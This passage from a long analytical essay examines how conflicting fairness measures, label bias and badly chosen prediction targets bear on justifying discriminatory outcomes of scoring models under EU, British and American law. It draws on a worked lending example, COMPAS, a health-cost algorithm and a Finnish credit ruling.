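| Title VII as the Office of Legal Counsel reads it | A rational link to a valid business purpose | The claimant | Passes, even without the study |

The prediction study helps the lender under the first four standards by showing that the model suits its aim, and the equal 60% figures help to answer the objection in *D.H.* that a test may mean something different for a minority. The lender still loses in the EU, and probably in Britain, because it has no evidence that it needed this model rather than a less harmful one. Under Title VII, this lack of evidence counts against the claimant.

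Suppose the claimant obtains the lender's data during the case, and her expert builds a rival model that catches 440 of the 450 defaulters and approves 60 more people from group B. A British court would probably find that missing ten defaulters does not unacceptably compromise the lender's aim. Under the 1991 Act, either side could win the argument over whether the rival model meets the lender's needs. On the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, the lender would win, because a model that misses ten more defaulters does not work just as well.

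## Measuring the difference when fairness measures conflict

Before the lender can justify the difference between groups A and B, someone has to decide how to measure it. The claimant will probably point to the approval rates, 75% and 50%. The lender may reply that 60% of the people it refused in each group would have defaulted. Both statements are true of the same 2,000 applicants, but the lender has something different to justify under each measure.

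### The main measures

Demographic parity requires the model to approve the same share of each group, regardless of whether the applicants would repay. The lender's model does not meet this requirement, because its approval rates differ by 25 percentage points between groups.

The equal error rates measure compares people who would behave the same way. Among applicants who would repay, the lender refuses 100 of 800 in group A and 200 of 600 in group B, so the false positive rates are 12.5% and 33.3%. Among those who would default, it approves 50 of 200 in group A and 100 of 400 in group B, so the false negative rate is 25% in both.

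Equal precision requires that, of the people the model flags, the same share in each group turn out to be defaulters. Here the shares are 150 of 250 and 300 of 500, both 60%.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 75% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 25% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| Default rate among those approved | 6.7% | 20% |

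A real lender could observe only the first and last rows, since the others depend on what refused applicants would have done. The last row also favours the lender's case, because approved applicants from group B default three times as often as those from group A. That makes the lender look lenient towards group B, whereas the false positive rate, which it can only estimate, makes it look harsh towards them.

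Calibration applies to scores rather than decisions. A score is calibrated within groups if, among the people to whom it assigns a 30% risk, about 30% default in each group. The lender's figures could come from a perfectly calibrated score with three levels:

| Predicted risk | Group A applicants | Would default | Group B applicants | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 700 | 35 | 200 | 10 |
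| 30% | 50 | 15 | 300 | 90 |
| 60% | 250 | 150 | 500 | 300 |

The lender refuses everyone at 60%. If it also refused everyone at 30%, the score would be just as well calibrated, but precision would be 55% in group A and 49% in group B. Equal precision depends partly on the lender's cutoff. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) shows that this is a general problem, even when the scores are the true probabilities. The paper uses a stricter standard, which the lender fails, requiring both precision and the default rate among approved applicants to match across groups. Its algorithm finds the most accurate decisions that meet the standard, but it needs each person's group as an input and may decide some cases by lottery.

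### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict between these measures became widely known through COMPAS, a program that American courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk, and among people who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely to have been rated low risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the program had equal precision, meaning that defendants rated high risk reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race.

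Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right. She analysed data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and confirmed that COMPAS had roughly equal precision at the usual cut-offs but very unequal error rates. Of these defendants, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended within two years. With base rates that far apart, a tool with equal precision must have unequal error rates of some kind.

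Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, trace the conflict between fairness measures to research on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s, when several authors proposed definitions of a fair test and found that they could not all be satisfied at once. According to Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Enough?*, this research had mostly died out by the end of the 1970s, partly because nobody could agree on what made discrimination unfair.

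### Why equal precision forces the gap

A short derivation of Chouldechova's result starts with a group of N people with base rate p, the share who would default. The group contains pN defaulters. The model misses a share of them equal to the false negative rate (FNR), so it correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) people.

Write PPV for precision. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. At 60% precision this is 0.4/0.6, or two wrong flags for every three right ones. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of people wrongly flagged. The false positive rate (FPR) is that number divided by the (1 − p)N people who would repay:

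FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A this gives 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.75, which is 12.5%. For group B it gives 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.75, which is 33.3%. Only the first factor, the odds of default, differs between the groups. It is 2.67 times as high in group B, so the false positive rate must be 2.67 times as high too. Group B has more defaulters, so the model flags more people in it. The same share of flags is wrong in both groups, so group B has more mistakes, and they fall on a smaller number of people who would have repaid.

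Better modelling can reduce both groups' false positive rates, but if precision and the false negative rate are each the same for both groups, the false positive rates will still differ unless precision reaches 100%.

### The theorem about scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone has chosen a cut-off. They set three conditions:

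1. The score is calibrated within each group.
2. People who would default have the same average score in both groups.
3. People who would repay have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same base rate.

The reason is arithmetic. If a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, p. That average is also the weighted average of the defaulters' mean score, x, and the repayers' mean score, y, so p = px + (1 − p)y. Under the second and third conditions, x and y are the same for both groups. The equation can then hold for two different values of p only if x is 1 and y is 0, meaning that every defaulter scores 100% and every repayer scores zero. The lender's three-level score is far from that. Defaulters' averages are fairly close, at 48% in group A and 52% in group B, but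 repayers average 13% in group A and 32% in group B.

When base rates are equal, some score always meets all three conditions, but it may be useless, such as one that gives everyone the same number. The theorem holds for any way of producing scores, so a lender could not avoid it by going back to human loan officers.

### What a repair costs

Suppose the lender decides to equalise the false positive rates. It finds a finer score within its top band and refuses 315 people from group B instead of 500. Of those 315, 240 would have defaulted and 75 would have repaid.

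| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 75% | 50% | 68.5% |
| False positive rate | 12.5% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 25% | 40% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% | 76% |

The change gives loans to 125 more people in group B who will repay and to 60 more who will not. Some applicants from group A have a new complaint, because the lender refuses them at a level of risk it accepts in group B.

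If the lender also kept precision at 60%, the identity implies that it could catch only about 112 of group B's 400 defaulters. Chouldechova found much the same for COMPAS, where equalising false positive rates at constant precision would have missed around 70% of Black defendants who reoffended. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let precision differ.

A repair that uses a separate cut-off for each group also raises a problem under the rule against direct discrimination. *Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* (Hacker, Wiedemann and Zehlike, 2020) notes that in *Marschall* the European Court of Justice did not allow an automatic, unconditional preference when candidates are re-ranked by a protected characteristic. American law prohibits employers from adjusting individual test results by race. The lender may do better to look for another model that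 treats everyone alike and has a smaller gap.

### How much of the gap is unavoidable

The theorems concern exact equality, which few people demand in practice. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, allowed differences of a few points. Using analysis and experiments on five real datasets, they found many models that came close to equality in precision and both error rates, even when base rates differed moderately. Near-equality was often easier to achieve when there were few loans or places to hand out. Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, built a method that adjusts a model's outputs to satisfy three conflicting measures as nearly as possible, with little loss of performance in their tests. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 datasets as evidence that the impossibility results often overstate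 the trade-offs in practice.

A tolerance of five points would not help the lender with its present model. If group A's figures stayed the same while group B's precision rose to 65% and its false negative rate to 30%, group B's false positive rate would still be 25%, twice group A's. A much better model would meet the tolerance. With 90% precision and a 10% false negative rate in both groups, the false positive rates would be 2.5% for group A and 6.7% for group B.

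But the better model passes only because the tolerance is a difference in percentage points. As a ratio, 6.7% is still 2.67 times 2.5%. Whether the relaxed results solve the problem therefore depends on whether one compares the groups by difference or by ratio. The difference is more common, but *No-Free-Fairness* (2026), which proves further impossibility results, uses the ratio of the groups' error rates. A difference is the better guide to how many people suffer, while a ratio shows how much worse a creditworthy applicant's odds are than those of her counterpart in the other group.

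Smola and Smola calculate how much unfairness a useful model must have. For a yes-or-no decision, they add the gap in approval rates to the larger of the two gaps in error rates. The total must be at least the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between the share of defaulters the model catches and the share of repayers it wrongly flags. In group A, the model catches 75% of defaulters and wrongly flags 12.5% of repayers, a difference of 62.5 points. The base rates differ by 20 points, so the total must be at least 12.5 points.

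The lender's actual total is 25 plus 20.8, or about 46 points, and it falls to 21.5 after the repair. Arithmetic alone accounts for little more than a quarter of the original 46 points. The lender may be unable to reach the minimum with the data it has, but to claim this, it needs evidence about those data, and citing the theorem is not enough.

In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) question the assumption that base rates are fixed. People may respond to how an institution treats them, for example by complying with a rule more often when the penalty is higher. An institution could first equalise its error rates, partly by randomising some decisions, and then set rewards and penalties so that both groups behave alike. The base rates would then be equal, and the conflict between equal error rates and equal precision would disappear. However,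 the same decision may then have different consequences for people in different groups. A lender that charged group B a larger penalty for default, to bring its default rate down to 20%, would very probably discriminate directly.

### What the theorems contribute to a justification

If a claimant objects that the model fails some fairness measure, the lender can fairly answer that every useful model would fail at least one. A court cannot reasonably require the lender to satisfy every measure at once, because that is mathematically impossible.

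That defence is limited because proportionality depends on whether the lender could have caused less harm, and the theorems still allow a wide range of better and worse models. Kleinberg and colleagues expressly declined to recommend how to resolve conflicts between the measures.

The theorems also apply whatever the reason for the difference in base rates. Group B's 40% could reflect low wages, higher interest rates charged by earlier lenders, or careless records. Hacker and colleagues argue that the cause matters a great deal under EU law, because a disparity that comes from biased training data will be hard to justify, while one that reflects a real and relevant difference between the groups will be easier. Even a base rate that looks factual may be doubtful. The COMPAS data record who was caught reoffending, and Chouldechova cites FBI figures according to which police cleared only 46%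 of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch one group's offenders more often, every measure that relies on those records will be distorted.

Someone still has to choose a measure, and the choice depends on how a mistake affects people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look. For detention, the false positive rate is the better measure, because a person whom a court wrongly detains loses her liberty. A doctor who applies one threshold to a clinical score needs the score to be calibrated.

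Refusing a loan is more like detention than screening, because the applicant usually gets no second review. Chouldechova shows that when a high score brings a penalty, the average penalty for innocent people differs between the two groups by the penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a wrongful refusal costs a creditworthy person £600, the average cost to creditworthy applicants is £75 in group A and £200 in group B, and equal precision does not reduce that difference.

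### Do unequal false positive rates matter morally?

Philosophers disagree about whether the lender's unequal false positive rates are unfair or merely a side effect of unequal risk.

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues for paying attention to error rates. In her view, precision concerns what a decision-maker has reason to believe about someone, whereas fairness concerns how people are treated. The balance an institution strikes between wrongly burdening people and wrongly sparing them reflects a judgement about whose interests count. She considers a difference in that balance between groups a sign of possible unfairness, but not proof.

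Robert Long reaches the opposite conclusion in *Fairness in Machine Learning: Against False Positive Rate Equality as a Measure of Fairness* (2021). A group's false positive rate depends on how risk is distributed among its members. The lender makes the same decision for two creditworthy people with identical files, whichever group they belong to, and the weaker files of others in their groups don't make either of them worse off. To equalise the rates, the lender would have to treat those two people differently.

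Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) supports a similar view with a thought experiment. Each person carries a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and people are divided at random between two rooms. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. This procedure does not seem to treat anyone unfairly. Yet if one room happens to contain more heavily weighted coins, the algorithm violates nearly every standard fairness measure, including equal error rates and equal precision, though it satisfies calibration within groups. Hedden concludes that, of the measures he considers, only calibration could be a requirement of fairness.

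The example shows that unequal error rates can arise without unfairness, but it is less helpful for deciding whether they did in a given case. Nobody caused the coins' weights by treating one room badly, and the labels are accurate by stipulation. A lender can't be sure that either condition holds for its applicants and data. Its data may be poorer for group B, and its choice of inputs may fit group A better. Calibration can also hide carelessness. A lender that considered only an applicant's postcode could have a well-calibrated score while refusing many people whose own records were excellent.

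Poe and El Mestari (2023) argue in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* that where groups really differ, the conflict between accurate outcomes and similar outcomes comes from the population itself, not from how researchers frame the problem. They argue that forcing similar outcomes therefore means making the data describe a false world. This is a strong objection to demographic parity as a universal rule, but a weaker one to equal error rates, because a perfectly accurate model would have equal error rates even if the groups' base rates were far apart.

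A legal justification may not require choosing one measure. The approval rates show that group B is at a disadvantage. Equal precision, if the lender can establish it, helps to show that the model suits its aim. The false positive rates show what share of creditworthy people are wrongly refused in pursuit of that aim, which a court needs to know when it weighs the harm. The lender makes a mistake if it cites equal precision to answer concerns about these refusals.

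### How European courts measure a disparity

European courts have mostly avoided formulas. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) review the case law and call the courts' approach "contextual equality". Judges decide case by case which groups to compare, what evidence to accept and how large a disparity must be to count. They often rely on common sense, without seeing any statistics.

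The European Court of Justice described a preferred method in *Seymour-Smith*, a case about a British rule that employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. It said the best approach was to compare the proportions of men who could and could not meet the requirement with the same proportions for women. In that case, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met it, and the Court did not regard the gap as large enough. But the Court has often departed from this method. In *Gerster*, it relied on women making up 87% of part-time staff in the Bavarian civil service, without examining the full-time staff.

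Many such cases implicitly apply a test that Wachter and colleagues call "negative dominance", under which the protected group must make up most of the people at a disadvantage and only a minority of those who benefit. This works fairly well for sex, since women are about half the population, but poorly for minorities. In their example, a company has 100 white and 10 black employees and disadvantages all 10 black employees. If it also disadvantages just 10 white employees, black employees are no longer a majority of those disadvantaged.

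They propose that courts look at demographic disparity instead, and at conditional demographic disparity in particular. Demographic disparity exists when the protected group's share of the people at a disadvantage is larger than its share of those who benefit. Group B makes up 67% of the lender's refusals and 40% of its approvals. To find the conditional version, one repeats the comparison among people who are alike in some relevant respect. Suppose that the lender's applicants divide by income like this:

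| | Group A | Group B | Group B's share of refusals | Group B's share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower income | 180 of 300 refused | 480 of 800 refused | 73% | 73% |
| Higher income | 70 of 700 refused | 20 of 200 refused | 22% | 22% |

The lender refuses both groups at the same rate within each income band, so the conditional disparity is zero. Overall approval rates differ only because more people in group B have lower incomes.

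The best-known real example comes from graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but women had applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants. In figures for six departments, women made up 32% of those admitted and 46% of those rejected. After an adjustment for department, the shares were 42% and 40%, a slight advantage for women.

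Conditional demographic disparity has a practical advantage over error rates because it can be calculated without knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid. It also measures the size of a disparity without determining whether it is too large. Wachter and colleagues leave that decision to the courts, along with the choice of which factors to condition on.

The choice of factors to condition on can determine the result. If the lender conditioned on its own risk score, the disparity would always be zero, because everyone with the same score gets the same decision. Even conditioning on income is contestable because, as Regoli and colleagues explain, it amounts to accepting income as a legitimate ground for the decision, which is part of what the lender has to prove. They add that if every variable that improves prediction counts as legitimate, hardly any indirect discrimination is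 left. The conditional figure is therefore best seen as a description of the lender's proposed justification, showing how much of the gap income would explain if relying on it were acceptable.

Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, applied both versions to three standard datasets, on reoffending, income and law students. They also trained models under a demographic parity constraint, which worked differently on each dataset. They concluded that the legal result depends on the case and the justification offered.

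### The four-fifths rule

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Four agencies published the rule in 1978 in their guidelines on employee selection, whose documentation requirements the Office of Legal Counsel now considers unlawful. The rule helps to decide whether a practice needs a justification, but an employer that fails it may still have a good defence, and passing it does not rule out a claim.

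The rule concerns jobs, but it is easy to apply to the lender. Group B's approval rate is 67% of group A's (50/75), so the lender fails. After the repair, the ratio would be 91% and the lender would pass. The figures in *Seymour-Smith* give 89%, which also passes, so the American rule of thumb and the European Court's intuition lead to the same result on those facts.

The rule has influenced computer scientists largely because it is easy to automate, but its simplicity causes problems. A lender that approves 98% of one group and 96% of another passes, because the ratio is nearly 98%, even though it refuses the second group twice as often. In a small firm, one or two hiring decisions can turn a pass into a failure. And because the rule compares only selection rates, it cannot distinguish a lender that refuses bad risks from one that refuses people at random.

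### Choosing the measure after seeing the results

With so many measures available, an organisation can usually find one that makes it look good. The lender could publish a report headed "Equal precision for all our customers" without making a false statement, and a campaigner could reply with the false positive rates. Wachter and colleagues warn that Europe's flexible standards could favour would-be discriminators, who can design systems around the measures that suit them best. Regoli and colleagues call this cherry-picking and connect it with "fairwashing", which means giving a false impression that a system respects ethical values.

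The lender can choose more than the measure. It could try several cut-offs and report the one at which precision happens to match. It could divide income into two bands or ten, and compare groups by points or by ratio. If a claimant accused it under the negative dominance test, it could split group B into subgroups so small that none formed a majority of the refusals. A claimant can also choose subgroups to suit her case, because if she tests enough of them, some will show a disparity by chance.

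Requiring more measures would not solve this. Smola and Smola prove that if the data for two groups differ at all, a model can satisfy any finite checklist and still violate some criterion not on it. They conclude that people must choose criteria deliberately for those whom the model affects. The choice is more credible if the lender makes and explains it before seeing the results. If the lender had decided at the outset that wrongful refusals were the harm to watch, it would have had to explain the rates of 12.5% and 33.3%, however good its precision looked.

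## Showing that the system serves a legitimate aim

Most lenders can easily name a lawful aim. Sargeant and Magnusson quote a judgment that the mortgage market "could not survive" unless lenders could protect the repayment of their loans. It is harder to show that the model serves that aim, because a model predicts whatever outcome its builders recorded in the training data, not "good lending" itself. Computer scientists call this recorded outcome the label or target.

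### From an aim to a target

The aim "limit losses from default" is too vague to test. A testable aim specifies the outcome, the people and the period, such as "reduce the share of money lent to new customers that is still unpaid after three years". Evidence could then show that the model fails to achieve this aim.

The lender must then turn this aim into a column in a database. Three years is a long time to wait for training data, so the lender might use "missed three payments in a row in the first year" instead. That is a reasonable substitute, although some borrowers who miss three payments go on to repay everything, and others only begin to struggle in the second year.

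The substitution matters most to a discrimination claim when the record is less accurate for one group than for the other. Suppose the lender's staff can offer struggling borrowers a payment holiday, which keeps missed payments off the record, and they offer it more readily to group A. Recorded defaults would then understate group A's difficulties, and the model would underestimate group A's risk. This kind of error is called label bias. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives two other examples: arrest data are biased against Black Americans because the police concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods, and medical records miss illnesses in people who receive worse care.

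### Fraud and recorded fraud

Suppose a public agency that pays grants wants a model to help it prevent fraud. Its only data on fraud are the cases its investigators recorded as fraud, so in practice the model's task is to find people who resemble those cases. The agency's claimants belong to two groups, C and D, which commit fraud at the same rate. The agency had investigated 30% of group C and 60% of group D, choosing people at random within each group.

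| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Actual frauds | 100 | 100 |
| Investigated | 300 | 600 |
| Frauds on record | 30 | 60 |
| Recorded frauds per claimant | 3% | 6% |
| Recorded frauds per investigation | 10% | 10% |

A model trained on these records, with everyone else counted as honest, will rate group D twice as risky as group C. The agency might then test it on records that the builders held out from training. The model predicts 3% for group C and 6% for group D, and the held-out records show the same rates. The test can't reveal the mistake because the held-out records come from the same lopsided investigations.

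Here the agency could correct the figures by dividing the number of frauds it found in each group by the number of people it investigated in that group, which gives 10% for both. This works because the agency chose people at random and, in this example, its investigators found every fraud among them. If they had followed tip-offs or hunches, the people they investigated would not have represented their groups, and the calculation would not give the true rates.

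Using the model can also perpetuate the error. If the agency divides next year's 900 investigations in proportion to predicted risk, group C gets 300 and group D gets 600. The records again show 30 and 60 frauds, which seems to confirm the model. Yet any random division of 900 investigations between these groups would find about 90 frauds. Concentrating on group D therefore doesn't advance the agency's aim, but it subjects 540 honest people in group D to investigation, compared with 270 in group C. The agency would have a legitimate aim and an accurate model of its records, but no evidence that treating the groups differently was suitable.

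Criminal justice has the same problem on a larger scale. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) concludes that COMPAS, an American score for predicting reoffending, is biased as a measure of reoffending but not of rearrest. The designers of COMPAS could have chosen a target closer to what courts care about, such as arrests for violent offences, but these are rare, so there are fewer cases to learn from.

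### The health algorithm that predicted costs

The best-documented case of a wrong target comes from American hospitals. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that chose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Patients scoring above the 97th percentile entered the care programme automatically, and doctors considered whether to enrol others above the 55th. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers applied tools of this type to about 200 million people a year.

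The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function than white patients with the same score. In a simulation that removed this gap, the share of Black patients among those admitted automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

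The program did not use race as an input. Its stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs, but it predicted the next year's medical costs. It did this about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of illnesses. This is partly because poverty makes it harder to get care. The researchers suggest it is also partly because of how doctors treat Black patients and how much those patients trust them. The program therefore underestimated Black patients' needs even though it predicted their costs accurately.

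To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three models the same way on the same kind of data, changing only what each predicted. They then looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
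| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting its own target, but none did very badly on the others. All three looked defensible on the usual measures, yet the share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first and the last. Doctors' judgement corrected only a little of the original program's bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

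The maker repeated the analysis on its own data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the result. The maker and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, keeping the same patients, inputs and training method. By their measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores under the old target. The new target reduced that difference by 84%, to 7,758.

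A hospital might defend the original target by saying that its aim was to save money. The researchers accept that this was part of the programme's purpose. But such programmes mainly prevent sudden deterioration, and they increase some other kinds of spending, so even a hospital that wanted to save money had reason to predict emergency costs instead of total costs. In Britain, saving money would also not be enough on its own as a legitimate aim. Writing down the aim before choosing the target would have exposed the mismatch between them much sooner.

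### When more data makes the model worse

A developer who suspects that a target is flawed may hope to compensate with more inputs. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) prove in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that adding inputs can instead worsen predictions of the true outcome. Suppose the police catch 30% of offences in one district and 60% in another. Someone with three arrests has probably committed about ten offences in the first district, but only about five in the second. Among people with the same record, living in the heavily policed district is therefore a sign of less offending. But any new offence there is twice as likely to lead to an arrest, so living there can still predict more arrests. If so, adding the district to a model trained on arrests will improve its predictions of arrests but worsen its predictions of crime.

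Their condition concerns how a feature correlates with the record and with the real outcome among people who are alike on the model's other inputs. If one correlation is positive and the other negative, leaving the feature out generally improves predictions of the real outcome. This version assumes that the prediction changes in a straight line with the feature. A developer can calculate the first correlation from the data but usually has to make an assumption about the second. When the researchers studied 25,918 felony arrests in an American county, they had to simulate who reoffended. Whether the neighbourhood belonged in the model depended on how strongly they assumed it affected behaviour.

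When the target records human judgements, a model can also learn the bias in them. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) uses 1,112 applications to a master's programme and treats the admissions officers' scores as correct. It then raises men's scores and lowers women's by varying amounts, and trains models on the altered scores without including applicants' sex in the inputs. The models used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text, and these revealed sex almost perfectly. Under the paper's formula, a model would reproduce about 91% of the bias, so if the altered scores favoured men by two points on average, the male version of an application would score about 1.8 points higher than the female version.

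The researchers reduced the problem by having language models score each application on hundreds of specific criteria, such as coursework, grades and work experience, and training on those scores instead. The selected groups of students were then stronger and less skewed by sex. If the lender had only loan officers' past decisions to learn from, it could do something similar by restricting the model to facts clearly relevant to repayment. The experiment is encouraging, but the researchers knew exactly what bias they had added, whereas a lender would have to guess how its officers had erred.

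### True differences and estimation error

Sargeant and Magnusson offer a way to organise these problems for British law. They imagine the true process that produces an outcome, such as each applicant's real chance of default given everything relevant to it. A lender never observes this process and must approximate it with a model. They call the model's estimate minus the true chance the estimation error:

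error = estimated risk − true risk

They then propose a standard called conditional estimation parity, which requires the average error to be the same across protected groups among people who are alike in legitimate features, such as income and debts. Suppose that applicants with a certain income and level of debt have a true risk of 20% in both groups, but the lender's model gives group A 21% and group B 26%. The errors are one point and six points, so the model violates the standard. If group B's true risk were 25%, the same predictions would meet the standard, because both errors would be one point.

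The distinction matters legally because a lender may treat life's unpredictability, which no model can remove, as real risk, but is responsible for errors that come from poor data or modelling. Sargeant and Magnusson do not expect courts to hold a lender liable for every such error. If the error falls much more heavily on one group, they think a court would look at what the lender did to find and reduce it.

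They test the target separately by comparing the chance of the recorded outcome with the chance of the real one, among people with the same legitimate features. If the gap is larger in one group than in another, the target may be discriminatory. The agency's fraud records fail this test because they are seven percentage points too low for group C and four too low for group D. However, the test measures only the size of the gap. Group C has the larger gap, but group D suffers from the extra investigations.

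Features must also be legitimate, which Sargeant and Magnusson take to mean that they would have a place in the true process. Hair length may help a poor model predict default because it is related to sex, but it would add nothing if the lender knew what actually affects repayment. A postcode is legitimate in flood insurance because it reflects the land and its history of flooding, but in university admissions it provides no information about merit and is probably a proxy for race or social class.

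This standard is more useful for justifying a disparity than a comparison of approval rates is, because it separates the part that reflects real risk from the part the lender created. Its weakness is that nobody knows the true risks. Sargeant and Magnusson acknowledge that estimation error is hard to measure, so a lender can't simply calculate whether it complies.

### The Finnish credit score

Sargeant and Magnusson test their framework on a Finnish decision because they found no reported British judgment on a comparable case. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* describes the case. In July 2015 a man in his thirties from a rural area tried to buy building materials online on credit. The credit company, Svea Ekonomi, refused him and at first said it did not have to give a reason. He had no record of missed payments. The company had not asked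 about his income and relied on a score that an outside firm calculated from his age, sex, first language and place of residence. The score gave fewer points to people in groups where bad credit records were more common. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman, or if his first language had been Swedish instead of Finnish.

Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled against the company in March 2018. It accepted that checking creditworthiness was a legitimate aim, but it defined this as assessing the individual's own credit behaviour, history, income and assets. Statistics about how other people had behaved could not do that on their own. The tribunal considered each feature separately:

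- **Sex** was unacceptable because the law prohibits its use in pricing financial services, whatever the statistics show.
- **First language** divided applicants along ethnic lines without a compelling reason.
- **Place of residence** failed because the company had no evidence that it showed anything about an individual's ability to repay.
- **Age** was not legitimate in this case, though it might be for young people with little credit history.

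Sargeant and Magnusson conclude that the company used data it already had and did not look for the data it needed. Income, debts and employment would have been legitimate features and would have improved its predictions. They also say that scoring Finnish and Swedish speakers differently violated conditional estimation parity, because the tribunal had decided that there should be no legitimate difference in creditworthiness between the two groups.

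That last step shows how much the framework depends on legal judgement. The tribunal did not measure anyone's true risk, and it excluded sex even though, according to AlgorithmWatch, men default more often. The "true process" therefore depends partly on what a lender may lawfully consider, which better data can't determine.

The case is also an imperfect guide to indirect discrimination. *Algorithms in credit scoring* (2021), by Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, reports that the tribunal classed the practice as direct discrimination on several grounds at once. According to Equinet, the company had cited economic reasons in its defence. The tribunal prohibited the practice under threat of a €100,000 fine, and the company did not appeal. Finland's data protection ombudsman later ordered the company to change how it assessed creditworthiness and to explain the logic of its automated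 decision to the person who had complained, according to the EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*.

### Is predictive accuracy enough?

Martínez-Ramil (2022), in *Discriminatory algorithms. A proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim?*, concludes from the European Court of Justice's case law that most discriminatory outputs of AI systems would count as indirect discrimination and meet the requirements for justifying it. Earlier academic writing had suggested the same. This is plausible because most organisations can name a legitimate aim, and a model that predicts well appears to serve it. Weerts and colleagues add that EU law has no concrete guidelines on when a measure is necessary, which makes it easier for an organisation with good statistics to argue that its system is.

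Many people intuitively think a feature is fair to use if it makes a model more accurate. Regoli and colleagues cite surveys of 2,157 online workers by Albach and Wright, in which a feature's effect on accuracy explained most of how fair people thought it was to use. But the respondents may well have assumed that an accurate model correctly predicted what mattered.

The health algorithm and the fraud example show that it is unsafe to assume an accurate model is suitable for its aim. Both models predicted the recorded outcomes well for both groups but served their stated aims badly for one of them. Accuracy on held-out records shows that a model has learned its target, but suitability depends on whether the target represents the aim, and no test on the same records can establish that.

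Regoli and colleagues also object that the prohibition would be nearly empty if every predictive feature were legitimate. This objection applies even when the records are perfect. Weerts and colleagues give the example of an employer that sets new recruits' pay according to their previous salaries. Previous salary may predict very accurately what a recruit will accept, but using it carries the existing pay gap between men and women into the new job. Weerts and colleagues think this could be indirect discrimination.

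Martínez-Ramil's conclusion that most systems would pass is most convincing where the target is close to the aim, as recorded default usually is to a lender's losses. It is much weaker for a hiring model that learns from managers' ratings. Hacker and colleagues expect courts to make organisations bear reasonable costs to avoid biased data and badly chosen targets, but they point out that a claimant usually needs the data and the model to show where a disparity came from. If the court never sees that evidence, an organisation with a poor target may pass because its accuracy figures are the only ones available. Martínez-Ramil may therefore be right about how cases will end, even if some of the systems that pass don't deserve to.

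### Testing the model against the real aim

The lender claims that 60% of the people it refused in each group would have defaulted. To support that claim, it needs outcomes for some of the people the model would refuse. The most direct method is to approve a small random sample of them, perhaps for smaller loans, and see who repays.

Tax authorities face a similar problem, because they learn about evasion only from the returns they audit. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) gives a simplified description of the American system, which audits a small random sample of returns to estimate overall evasion and uses a formula to select riskier returns for other audits. In the paper's experiments, even a 10% random sample could reduce the bias in such estimates by a factor of more than 2.5.

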